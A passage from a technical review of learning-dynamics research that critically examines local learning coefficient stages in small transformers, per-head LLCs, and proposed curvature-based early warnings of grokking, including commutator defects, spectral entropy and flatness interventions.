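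The LLC of each solution is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. Rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, which leaves 17 such directions and an LLC of 8.5. In the pentagon, the three weights of the ignored input can also change slightly without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.06874 and the hexagon's is 0.04819.

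According to the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner should favour the pentagon when it has few examples and the hexagon when it has many. If we ignore the formula's smaller terms, the switch comes at about n = 450 examples, where 0.02055n equals 1.5 log n. If the formula uses half the squared error, as the paper's probability model does, the switch comes at about 1,000. Sampling experiments confirmed the main transition.

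Ordinary training moved between the same polygons. The loss stayed level between sudden drops, and the estimated LLC jumped up at each drop, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". The paper proposes the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that each such jump in training has an underlying Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions.

Nobody has proved this, and no theorem connects transitions over the number of examples with jumps over training steps. A rival explanation needs no Bayesian argument. In deep linear networks, under some assumptions, training stays near one saddle point for a while and then moves to the next, and each saddle has fewer directions of descent than the one before. The two-weight network introduced at the start is a simple example. If its weights start near the saddle at the origin, they stay there for a while before moving to a minimum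 such as (1, 1), where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. On this account, the number of negative eigenvalues would be the natural marker of a stage.

The autoencoder is also weak evidence that the LLC is better than every Hessian statistic. For both the pentagon and the hexagon, the LLC is exactly half the Hessian's rank, so counting nonzero eigenvalues would separate them equally well.

### Two transformers

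The language model has two layers of eight attention heads each, no other hidden layers, and about 3.36 million weights. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 5,000. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, using AdamW with weight decay.

The second transformer has 51,717 weights and learns a synthetic task, in-context linear regression. Each training sequence has its own hidden list of four random numbers and contains up to eight examples. Each example has four inputs followed by an output, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus noise. The network has to predict each output from its inputs and the earlier examples. Since the hidden numbers change with every sequence, it can't store them in its weights and has to infer them from the examples. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with the Adam optimizer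 and no weight decay.

Neither network trained on the same data twice, so there was no fixed set to memorize. The stages are therefore changes in how each network makes its predictions, and they test a broader claim about learning phases than grokking does.

### Dividing a training run at its plateaus

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and looked for plateaus, where the curve briefly stops rising or falling. They reset the random seed at each checkpoint so that every sampling run received the same noise, which made the curve smoother. They fitted a smooth curve through the estimates with a Gaussian process and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero.

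The slope passes through zero at a peak or a trough, so the boundary is easy to find. At a shoulder, where a rising curve flattens and then rises again, the slope may come close to zero without reaching it. The method accepts a point there if the slope's absolute value is at a local minimum and below a chosen tolerance.

Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to take the slope against the step t or against log t. The last choice matters only at shoulders, where the curve flattens without turning. The slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so both are zero at the same peaks and troughs. But if the LLC grows in proportion to log t, its slope against log t is constant and shows no plateau, while its slope against t shrinks towards zero and eventually drops below any tolerance,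 which counts as a plateau.

The smoothed curve at any step also depends on later checkpoints, and a shoulder is recognizable only once the curve starts to move again. As it stands, the method finds boundaries in a finished run but does not predict them.

### What changed in each stage

The plateaus divide each network's training into five stages. The first five rows of the table describe the language model (LM), and the last five describe the regression model (LR).

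| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions, learns common short phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
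| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero, whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many final normalization weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
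| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

Some of the matches are close. The language model's predictions were closest to the statistics of adjacent token pairs at around step 900. Before then, deleting its information about token positions barely changed its loss, but afterwards the deletion raised it noticeably. In the regression model, the average squared prediction reached its minimum of 0.1 slightly after step 1,000. A network that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero, because the hidden numbers average zero.

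Other changes span more than one stage. The scores used to identify previous-token heads rose through both LM3 and LM4. The heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to exchange information in LM2, before the mechanism was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

Hoogland and colleagues first divided the run into stages and then searched for changes that accompanied each one. Because a network changes constantly during training, a search over enough measurements will probably find a change in any long interval. A useful control would place boundaries at random steps and count how many measured changes match them. They report no such control, and they describe the stages as only roughly coinciding with the changes.

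The stages are repeatable. Across five random seeds, every language model went through LM1 to LM4, and every regression model went through all five of its stages. The language models differed only late in training, where the LLC estimates are noisy and LM5 split in two in three of the five runs. However, the regression runs varied so little that they cannot show whether the LLC and the network's behaviour are linked or merely follow the same schedule. Testing this would require runs in which the behaviour changes earlier or later, to see whether the LLC boundary moves with it.

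Like the two-layer model, a one-layer language model came closest to the token-pair statistics at step 900 and began using positions then. But its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, while the two-layer model's rose, and step 900 was its second stage boundary instead of its first. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate the drop. The two models therefore changed behaviour in the same way at the same time but had different LLC curves, though the sampler's settings also differed.

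The signs in the table indicate how much each boundary depends on the analyst's choices. If the LLC rises in one stage and falls in the next, the boundary is a peak, and the reverse gives a trough. If the LLC moves in the same direction in both stages, the boundary is a shoulder. Four of the eight boundaries are shoulders: LM1–LM2, LM4–LM5, LR1–LR2 and LR3–LR4. LM1–LM2 and LR1–LR2 match clear changes in behaviour. LR3–LR4 is more doubtful, because the same shrinking of normalization weights continues through both stages.

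### The LLC rises in most stages and falls in some

The test loss fell in all ten stages, but the LLC rose in seven and fell in three. In grokking on modular addition, the LLC fell as the network generalized. The LLC can therefore rise or fall while a network is learning. It can rise as the network gains a new ability, as in LR2, and fall as the network simplifies how it computes something it can already do.

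Hoogland and colleagues partly explain why the LLC falls in the regression model. A transformer's normalization layers multiply each internal signal by a learned weight. If that weight reaches zero, the signal disappears, and the weights that would have processed it no longer affect the output. Similarly, when one matrix feeds another and the first loses one dimension of its output, one weight in every row of the second becomes irrelevant. With 64 rows, that would lower the LLC by 32. This argument requires the weights to reach exactly zero, but many only came close. Hoogland and colleagues also do not know whether the collapse accounts for the whole decrease. The collapse happened without weight decay, so something else in the training process caused it.

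The three stages in which the LLC fell, LM3, LR3 and LR4, are a problem for the Bayesian interpretation. The loss fell in these stages too, so both main terms of the free energy favour the later solution for any number of examples. A Bayesian learner comparing just those two solutions would prefer the later one from the start and never switch. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that neither their example of a Bayesian transition nor the theory of saddle points accounts for these stages. Smaller terms in the free energy might help explain them. But training can settle for a while on a solution that a Bayesian learner would skip, so the analogy between training and Bayesian learning is at best incomplete.

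### The Hessian on the regression model

Hoogland and colleagues also estimated the Hessian trace and the largest eigenvalues for the regression model at checkpoints throughout training, using a batch of 1,024 sequences. The loss is squared error, so it cannot flatten just because the model's predictions become more confident.

The curvature and the LLC rose together in the first part of LR2. At around step 20,000 the curvature began to fall, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. Both then fell in the first part of LR3, until the curvature began to rise at around step 120,000. The LLC kept falling until step 320,000. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that only one of the four stage boundaries is visible in the Hessian statistics. It is most likely LR3–LR4, at step 126,000, which is close to the second turn in the curvature.

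The LLC curve defined the four stage boundaries, so the LLC finds all four by construction, and the Hessian's score of one out of four is less bad than it sounds. If the turning points of the curvature had defined the stages instead, the LLC would have missed the boundary at step 20,000.

That turning point may also mark a real change. At around step 23,000, the network's gain from seeing eight examples instead of four stopped growing, although it kept getting better at using the first four. Its response to unusually large inputs changed at about the same time. From about step 4,000 to step 23,000 it had been recovering its performance on moderately large inputs, and afterwards its predictions for the most extreme ones moved back towards zero. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that performance on extreme inputs may reveal further stages within LR2 and LR3. No LLC boundary lies near step 23,000.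 A single match noticed after the fact is weak evidence, but some of the matches for the LLC are no stronger.

A fairer comparison would date the changes from the model's behaviour alone, then score both the LLC and the Hessian statistics against those dates. It should also include the loss, which takes almost no compute to record. Hoogland and colleagues say that two of the four boundaries, LR1–LR2 and LR2–LR3, are clearly visible in the regression model's loss. Judged against the boundaries found with the LLC, the loss alone therefore does better than the Hessian statistics in this model, and the LLC adds only the boundaries at either end of LR4. The loss is less helpful in the language model, but Hoogland and colleagues report no Hessian comparison there.

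The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because in the regression model it rose steadily for the first 250,000 steps and then fell. A higher learning rate generally makes sharp solutions less stable, so the increase may have helped reduce the curvature after step 20,000. It cannot by itself explain why the curvature started rising at step 120,000, when the learning rate was still increasing. None of the LLC boundaries is at step 250,000, which is some evidence that the stages are not artefacts of the schedule.

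### Do the largest eigenvalues explain the difference?

Hoogland and colleagues say the measures disagree because the largest eigenvalues dominate the Hessian statistics, whereas finer details of degeneracy dominate the LLC. Their claim about the Hessian statistics is true by definition for the largest eigenvalue, but for the trace it depends on the spectrum.

The formula for the LLC estimate in a quadratic basin makes the explanation at least plausible. With their settings for the regression model (nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3), a direction with eigenvalue 0.2 contributes 1/4 to the estimate, half the maximum of 1/2. In such a basin, the rise of 149 in LR2 would require at least 298 directions, under 1% of the network's weights, to go from almost flat to strongly curved. The trace can fall at the same time if a few large eigenvalues shrink enough.

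Later, the LLC falls while curvature rises, much as in the quadratic network on modular addition. A possible cause there was that fewer units performed the same computation, and something similar may have happened here. As the normalization weights collapsed, the regression model's prediction came to depend on a handful of internal dimensions. The weights that stopped mattering would lower the LLC, and the prediction would become more sensitive to the few that remained. Computing the curvature for the final layer alone could test this conjecture.

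The explanation also combines two claims. The first is that the trace and the largest eigenvalue summarize the spectrum poorly. The second is that even the whole spectrum is insufficient, because it misses quartic directions. The experiment supports the first claim but does not test the second, since it used neither the rank nor the eigenvalue density.

The regression model is small enough that a single machine could compute every eigenvalue of its full Hessian at selected checkpoints. The matrix has about 2.7 billion entries, or about 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. Putting the eigenvalues into the quadratic formula would give the LLC predicted from curvature alone. If this estimate followed the sampled LLC curve, the Hessian would contain the stage boundaries, and only the choice of summary would explain why they were missed. If the sampled values were much higher than the estimate, quartic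 or higher-order directions would be the likely reason.

The batch of 1,024 sequences would limit that test. Each sequence gives eight predictions, so the G part of the Hessian has at most 8,192 nonzero eigenvalues on such a batch, whatever the true number. The batch matters less for the trace, which is right on average because it is an average over sequences. The largest eigenvalue comes out too high on average because it partly reflects quirks of the batch. For the LLC, the sampler drew its batches from about a million sequences.

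Hoogland and colleagues also argue that the LLC takes less compute for large networks, since the compute needed for the full Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights. Their argument applies to the full matrix, but the trace and the largest eigenvalue need only Hessian-vector products. For the regression model, ten chains of 5,000 steps at each of 190 checkpoints take 9.5 million sampling steps, 19 times the number of training steps. Estimating the trace with 100 random vectors per checkpoint would take 19,000 Hessian-vector products. The LLC curve has to be much more informative than the trace to justify the extra compute.

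### The LLC of single attention heads

A stage boundary for a whole network does not show which part changed, so *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates a separate LLC for each of the 16 attention heads in the same kind of two-layer language model. For each head, the sampler moves only that head's weights, which gives a weight-refined LLC. Measuring the loss on a different kind of text gives a data-refined LLC.

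The LLCs of a network's parts do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), the LLC is 1/2. If one weight stays fixed at 1, the loss is quadratic in the other, so each weight has an LLC of 1/2. These sum to 1 rather than 1/2 because the weights can compensate for each other only when both are free to move. A fall in the LLC of the whole network, as in LM3, can therefore come from a new interaction between heads even if no single head's LLC falls.

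The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by curve shape with a clustering algorithm, and the groups matched a classification based on what the heads do. Some heads attend to the previous token, some to the current one, and some are induction heads. Wang and colleagues call the rest multigram heads, because deleting one tends to hurt the prediction of multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC had memorized more multigrams, while heads with a lower LLC followed simple rules, such as induction or matching an opening bracket with a closing one.

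This evidence is better than the evidence for the stage boundaries in one respect, because the classification of the heads does not use the LLC. It shows that the LLC curves sort the heads by function, but it does not show that changes in the LLC caused the heads to specialize.

Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test by measuring the LLC on computer code. Because code is full of repeated names and syntax, they expected induction heads to have a higher LLC on code than on general text, and heads specialized in multigrams that are rare in code to have a lower one. Both expectations held. The two induction heads, which had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text at the end of training, also had different LLCs on code. From this, they predicted that the head with the higher LLC specialized in patterns common in code. They then deleted each head in turn and looked at the predictions that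 worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC, the affected passages contained more punctuation and special characters. The LLC suggested a difference that a separate experiment then confirmed, which is a stronger use of it than matching two curves after the fact.

Wang and colleagues also found that some structure vanishes during training. They measured each head's LLC on data generated by a one-layer transformer, because such a network can learn only simple multigrams. Early in training, this LLC was close to the head's LLC on ordinary text. Around LM3, it began to fall relative to the LLC on ordinary text in all heads. They interpret this as the network losing some of its information about simple multigrams as more complex mechanisms took its place. For example, the heads that became previous-token, current-token and induction heads were helping to predict simple multigrams at step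 8,500 but had taken on other roles by the end of training.

The regression model lost an ability in a similar way. It improved on moderately large inputs during LR2, then got worse on them between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, even as its loss on typical sequences kept falling. Neither the test loss nor a count of abilities gained would reveal this decline. The LLC fell during most of this period, but the curvature also fell until about step 120,000, so either curve would have given some sign that the network was changing.

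Wang and colleagues also compared the Hessian with the LLC, and found that in the language model the Hessian trace contained related information about development but showed it less clearly. This is a milder result than in the regression model, where the Hessian missed three of four boundaries, and it suggests that the poor performance there may not carry over to language models.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Angelica Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found curvature changing at a transition, in language models trained to fill in missing words. As Hoogland and colleagues describe the result, attention heads that follow grammatical structure emerged as the Fisher information spiked. Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. With cross-entropy loss, the Fisher information matrix equals the G part of the Hessian, so the spike was a rise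 in curvature. The result shows only that the heads and the spike coincided at one transition, where the circuit-efficiency account of grokking would lead one to expect curvature to fall.

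## Order-dependence of gradient steps as an early warning

If curvature changed well before a model generalized, researchers could use that change to predict generalization. Yongzhong Xu argues in three 2026 preprints that such a warning exists. Xu mostly tracks how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order, rather than Hessian eigenvalues. Xu also set an alarm rule using one group of tasks and applied it unchanged to another, which makes the claim easier to test than most.

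### Two steps in either order

Take two batches of training examples, A and B, and a network with weights w. Let g_A and H_A be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch A, and define g_B and H_B likewise. A gradient step on A with learning rate η moves the weights to w − ηg_A. The Hessian gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move, so the gradient on B is now about g_B − ηH_B g_A. After a step on B, the weights are

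w_AB ≈ w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

Taking B first and A second gives

w_BA ≈ w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The difference between them, called the commutator, is

w_AB − w_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Xu divides the length of this vector by the product of the lengths of the two steps, η‖g_A‖ and η‖g_B‖, and calls the result the commutator defect. The learning rate cancels out to leading order. Each estimate takes four gradient computations, and Xu reports the median over several pairs of batches.

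The defect is zero if the loss is flat, because both Hessians are zero, but it can also be zero when the loss is curved. Suppose there is one weight, with value 0, and the losses on both batches have their minimum at 1, with curvature 10 on A and 2 on B. A step on either batch multiplies the distance to 1 by a fixed factor, so the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. If the minimum for B moves to 2, the gradients are −10 and −4 and the defect is 20/40, or 0.5. The curvatures are the same in both cases, and the defect changes only because the two minima are now at different values of the weight.

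The defect also depends on the size of the gradients. If both gradients halve and the Hessians stay the same, the commutator halves but the divisor falls to a quarter, so the defect doubles. Gradients shrink once a network has memorized its training data, and in one of the preprints Xu rescales the steps when gradients become too small for ordinary numerical precision. With cross-entropy loss, the Hessian also tends to shrink as the network's predictions become more confident, which tends to lower the defect. A tenfold rise in the defect could therefore come from higher curvature, smaller gradients or more disagreement between batches. Plotting the gradient lengths and the sharpness beside the defect would help separate these causes.

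### A narrow path through weight space

Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, using half of each operation's table as training data. With a weight decay of 1, the networks generalized on addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² after roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps. They never generalized on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab, so these two serve as controls.

Xu saved the attention matrices every 100 steps and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In the networks that grokked, a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance in a matrix's path. This is far more than a random walk would give, but the share was also fairly high in runs without weight decay, so a narrow path is not specific to grokking.

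Xu then compared the commutator with 16 to 24 main directions of this kind and found that nearly all of the commutator's length lay outside them. Xu interprets this to mean that the network moves along a narrow path during memorization while curvature builds up in the directions across it, until the network escapes to the generalizing solution. In the runs that grokked, the defect reached 500 to 2,000 times its early value.

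The evidence that the curvature is orthogonal to the path is much weaker. In a space of 290,000 dimensions, 24 directions capture only about 0.9% of the length of a random vector, so almost any vector would look orthogonal to them. The commutator had 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of its length in the path's main directions as in random ones, so it leaned slightly towards the path.

The main directions also contribute less to generalization than their share of the variance suggests, because much of what the network needs to generalize lies in directions with little variance. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained one transformer on two or three operations at once, with a separate output layer for each, then rebuilt the trained networks from their starting weights plus a few main directions of the training path. In one three-operation network, a single direction held 92% of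 the variance but gave accuracies of only 20–48%. Five directions held 99.3% and gave accuracies above 96% on all three operations.

### Negative eigenvalues

Xu also estimated the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at regular checkpoints in the multi-task networks. The table shows the results for networks trained on addition and multiplication, averaged over three seeds.

| Weight decay | Steps to generalize on addition | Most negative eigenvalue |
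|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | −63.4 ± 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | −35.7 ± 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | −17.4 ± 7.9 |
| 0 | never | −49.5 ± 15.6 |

Among the runs with weight decay, those with more negative eigenvalues generalized faster. But the networks without weight decay had the second most negative eigenvalue and never generalized. Judging by the eigenvalue alone, they should have generalized within about 16,000 steps. The weight decay setting orders all four rows correctly, and using it doesn't require computing a Hessian.

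Similar eigenvalues also do not imply similar generalization times across tasks. Networks trained on three operations with a weight decay of 1 had eigenvalues between −10 and −19, similar to those of the two-operation networks with a weight decay of 0.1, but they generalized after 12,000 to 31,000 steps instead of 98,000.

Xu suggests that the eigenvalue for each operation's own loss predicts which operation the network learns first. In two of three seeds, the network first learned the operation with the more negative eigenvalue in mid-training. But it learned multiplication first in all three, so always guessing multiplication would have been more accurate.

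The estimates may be unreliable. Xu ran power iteration on −H, which converges to the most negative eigenvalue of H only if that eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than the sharpness. Otherwise one has to shift all the eigenvalues by a constant first. Xu acknowledges that the results are sensitive to the starting vector and convergence.

### The lead before generalization

Under Xu's rule, the warning begins at the first step where the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three measurements. Xu (2026) applied this rule to two sequence tasks in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a list of actions, and in the Dyck task it tracks how many brackets are open at each point in a string. The Dyck networks had only 50 training strings.

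| Task | Onset came before generalization | Lead as share of time to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, learning rate 0.001 | 12 of 12 runs | about 40% on average |
| Two operations | 15 of 15 runs | 5–70%, depending on weight decay |
| Three operations | 9 of 9 runs | 77–97%, depending on weight decay |
| SCAN | 11 of 12 runs | 44–97% in single runs |
| Dyck | 15 of 15 runs | 17–98% in single runs |

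For single operations, the lead time was 600 to 1,600 steps. In the multi-task networks, Xu counts 42 successes out of 42, but 27 of these come from nine networks that each learned three operations. The three results from each network are not independent because they share one set of weights.

The onset consistently comes before generalization, but any quantity that changes early in training will precede a late transition. The harder test is whether the onset comes earlier in runs that generalize earlier, and there is little sign of this across seeds on the sequence tasks. At one SCAN learning rate, two runs had their onset at step 1,500, but one generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. At one Dyck learning rate, all three runs had their onset at step 200 but generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a lower rate, the run with the earliest onset, at step 1,000, was the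 last to generalize, at step 44,000.

Xu found that across learning rates the lead grows as a power of the time to generalize, with exponents of 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. Xu sees exponents above 1 as an advantage, because the warning then covers a larger share of training when training is slow. But an exponent above 1 could also appear if the onset were unrelated to generalization. If the onset always came at step 1,000, a run that generalized at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that generalized at step 20,000 would have a lead of 19,000, so a tenfold increase in the time to generalize would increase the lead nineteenfold.

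In Xu's modular arithmetic runs, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00003 raised the average time to generalize from about 2,700 steps to about 136,000, a factor of 50. The onset of order-dependence moved only from about step 1,600 to about step 8,000.

The fitted formulas also give impossible results for slow runs, where Xu considers the warning most useful. For SCAN, Xu gives the lead as 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the time to generalize. The slowest run generalized at step 115,000, so the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training began.

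The lead also depends considerably on how generalization and onset are defined. For one Dyck seed, Xu reports a lead of 2,700 steps when generalization means at least 98% accuracy on three consecutive evaluations. Elsewhere in the same preprint, generalization means first reaching 95% accuracy, and the lead for that seed is 400 steps. In two-operation networks with a weight decay of 0.3 or less, the defect spiked to between 100 and 5,000 times its baseline and fell back, while its running median stayed flat until just before generalization. Xu's rule counts the first such spike as the onset, which could explain why the leads are longest at low weight decay. Requiring a sustained rise would give much shorter warnings there.

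### False alarms and misses

The two operations that never generalized are the best test of the warning. In those runs the defect grew to 30–50 times its early value, well past the tenfold mark, so Xu calls the onset necessary but not sufficient. With a weight decay of 1 and three seeds for each operation, 12 runs generalized and six did not. If the warning occurred in all 18, it would be correct for only the 12 that generalized and would not help predict whether a run will generalize.

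A higher threshold would have separated the runs that generalized from those that did not, because the defect grew at least 513-fold in the first group and at most 47-fold in the second. But the defect reaches these levels late, and Xu reports that the two groups overlap early in training. The threshold would also have to change with the learning rate, because the peak defect was about 10,000 at the lowest rate and between 20 and 60 at the higher ones. Xu also found a comparable early rise in the defect when training on the four learnable operations without weight decay, and concludes that local curvature measurements may not be enough to predict grokking.

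The later preprint on sequences is less careful on this point. It reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of them generalized. The alarm may still have gone off in some of them.

The rule also misses runs. In the sweep over six learning rates, Xu found that the same four operations generalized at every rate, which makes 72 runs if every seed succeeded. Only 43 had a detectable onset and entered the fit. The misses matter less in practice than the false alarms, because at the highest learning rates generalization came within 1,000 steps, leaving little to forecast. Still, neither the commutator warning nor the forecast that Notsawo and colleagues drew from early oscillations of the loss comes with an error rate.

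The three preprints have one author and use the same rule and similar methods, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The networks have between 150,000 and 1.5 million weights, and all the tasks are synthetic. Xu has published the code and estimates that the single-task experiments take about nine hours on one Apple desktop or laptop chip. An independent replication that counts alarms in the controls would therefore need little computing time.

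### Blocking and boosting

Xu also altered the gradients while training the single-operation networks. After step 500, Xu split each gradient into a part along 16 main directions, taken from an earlier run, and a remainder, then removed a fraction of the remainder. Removing more of it delayed generalization more. Removing three-quarters caused a delay of 600–800 steps, or 20–25%, and when Xu removed all of it, none of 12 runs generalized. Partially removing the gradient outside 16 random directions had almost no effect. Xu concludes that motion outside the main directions is necessary for grokking.

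The complete block provides little evidence, because restricting the gradient to 16 random directions also prevented generalization. The main directions come only from the attention matrices, so a complete block also stops the gradient from updating the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the output layer. This leaves the network barely able to learn, so it does not grok.

The partial removals are more informative, but their random control is weak. Sixteen random directions contain about 0.7% of a typical gradient's length, so removing half of the gradient outside them roughly halves the whole gradient. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which largely undoes a uniform shrinkage. We would therefore expect the random control to have little effect whether or not the main directions are special. By contrast, removing the gradient outside the main directions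 changes the balance between them and everything else, and this change seems to slow generalization.

In multi-task networks the same intervention had a much larger effect. Removing 1% of the remainder delayed generalization by 29% in a two-operation network, and removing 7% roughly tripled the time, to about 42,500 steps. With 10% removed, the network did not generalize before training stopped at 50,000 steps. Xu reports this as a sharp cliff, but the network may only have needed more time. With 50% removed, it generalized at about 36,900 steps. In a three-operation network, removing 5% delayed generalization less than removing 2%. Each of these dose-response curves comes from one seed, and Xu's runs with three seeds differ by thousands of steps even without intervention.

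To test whether the defect is enough to cause grokking, Xu pushed the weights along the commutator direction every 50 steps, with pushes 50 to 500 times as long as a gradient step. All 27 runs generalized at about the usual time, around step 3,200, as they did with pushes in random directions. Even the longest pushes may have been no larger than one AdamW step. If a gradient step means the learning rate times the clipped gradient, its length is at most 0.001, so the longest push is at most 0.5. One AdamW step can move 290,000 weights by up to 0.001 each, for a total length of up to about 0.54.

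The sequence tasks gave a different result. For Dyck, one large push along the commutator direction cut the time to generalize from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, and for SCAN the same kind of push prevented generalization within the training budget. Xu reports that adding noise sped up SCAN by 32% relative to the fastest of three baseline runs, but the reported step counts give a difference of roughly 11%, with about 8,500 steps for the run with noise and 9,500 for the fastest baseline. In the same preprint, three runs with no intervention at the same learning rate generalized after 6,500 to 7,200 steps. The Dyck speed-up is larger, but Dyck runs with no intervention at that learning rate took from 2,900 to 7,500 steps, so it also needs testing with more seeds.

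None of these experiments changes only curvature. Blocking prevents motion in certain directions but could leave the curvature there as high as before. Pushing moves the weights to a place where the curvature may be higher or lower. The results are compatible with the view that the network must move in many directions to generalize and that the defect rises as a by-product of this reorganization. Xu comes close to saying this, describing the defect in modular arithmetic as a signature of the barrier between the two solutions rather than a cause one can manipulate directly. Sharpness-aware minimization does at least target curvature.

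### Two rival signals

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* proposes a warning based on the network's internal representations. The method takes the activations of the last hidden layer on 512 training examples, computes the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix and rescales them to add up to 1. The entropy of the rescaled eigenvalues is 1 if the activations vary equally in every direction and 0 if they vary in only one. In one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, a marked drop in entropy came before generalization in all ten seeds, by 1,020 steps on average. This is a short warning compared with the average of 14,360 steps the networks took to generalize.

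*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* also gives a critical entropy of 0.609 and claims that every run crossed it before generalizing. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalization, which ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across seeds. Entropy falls steadily during training, so seeds that generalized at an entropy above 0.609 must have done so before crossing the threshold. The paper also fits a formula for the remaining time and tests it on held-out seeds. The average error is 3.2% at the last checkpoint before generalization, when almost no time is left to forecast, and the 95% interval for a single run is about ±6,000 steps.

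The entropy signal can also give false alarms. A network without attention memorized addition modulo 41, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but it did not generalize within 80,000 steps. The threshold comes from a different architecture, so this may only mean that each architecture needs its own threshold.

The intervention on entropy is better targeted than Xu's. Mixing 10% of another example's activations into those of each example kept the entropy higher and delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps. When the weight norm was also made to follow its baseline trajectory, the delay was about 8,300 steps. Mixing also blurs the input to the output layer and changes the gradients, so the delay may have causes other than the higher entropy, as the authors acknowledge.

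Xu's second signal comes from the weight updates. Xu arranges the last ten changes in the attention weights between checkpoints as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how much the weights moved in each of up to ten perpendicular directions, and Xu tracks the gap between the squares of the second and third singular values. Xu found that this gap shrank before generalization in all 18 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 39 on average, and in only one of 18 runs without it. According to Xu, the network in that one run unexpectedly generalized late, at step 41,700, so it may not be a false alarm. The gap also did not shrink in the networks trained with weight decay on the two operations that never generalized. This control is more important because it rules out that the signal merely detects weight decay.

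The singular-value gap does better than the commutator defect on these controls, although it measures how the weights move, not how the loss curves. But Xu measures the gap's decline from its highest value before generalization to its value at generalization, which nobody knows in advance. The gap also scales with the square of the step length, so making the updates ten times smaller in every direction reduces it a hundredfold. Dividing the gap by the total squared length of the updates would remove that effect. Testing a fixed threshold for this ratio on fresh runs of all six operations would then give an error rate, which all three signals lack.

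## Making solutions flatter or sharper on purpose

Xu's interventions changed the direction of the weight updates without controlling the curvature. A more direct test is to push a network towards sharper or flatter solutions and check whether it still generalizes. Two papers report such tests and reach different conclusions. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) pushed networks towards sharp solutions, saw lower accuracy on held-out data, and concluded that flatness is necessary for generalization. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) pushed networks towards flat solutions on modular addition, found that they did not generalize, and concluded that flatness does not drive generalization.

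These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because making networks sharper tests whether generalization requires flatness, while making them flatter tests whether flatness is enough. Han and colleagues do not claim that it is enough. They write that a flat network can fail if its training examples are unrepresentative, and that encouraging flatter solutions does not improve accuracy much. A flat network that only memorizes is therefore not evidence against their view, but a sharp network that generalizes is.

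### Relative flatness and confidence

Han and colleagues measure relative flatness, which Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, introduced as a curvature measure that rescaling the weights does not change. Let w_s be the last-layer weights that feed output s, and let H_ss′ be the block of the Hessian that holds the second derivatives with respect to w_s and w_s′. Then

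relative flatness = Σ (w_s · w_s′) × trace of H_ss′

where the sum runs over all pairs of outputs. Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter solution. Petzka and colleagues link the measure to generalization under certain conditions, mainly that the training examples represent the data well in the network's own features. In ordinary linear regression, they note, penalizing it amounts to ridge regression, which penalizes the squared weights. So even this measure is closely related to the weight norm.

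For networks trained with cross-entropy loss, Han and colleagues replace the sum with an upper bound that takes little compute. For one example it is

‖W‖² × ‖u‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²)

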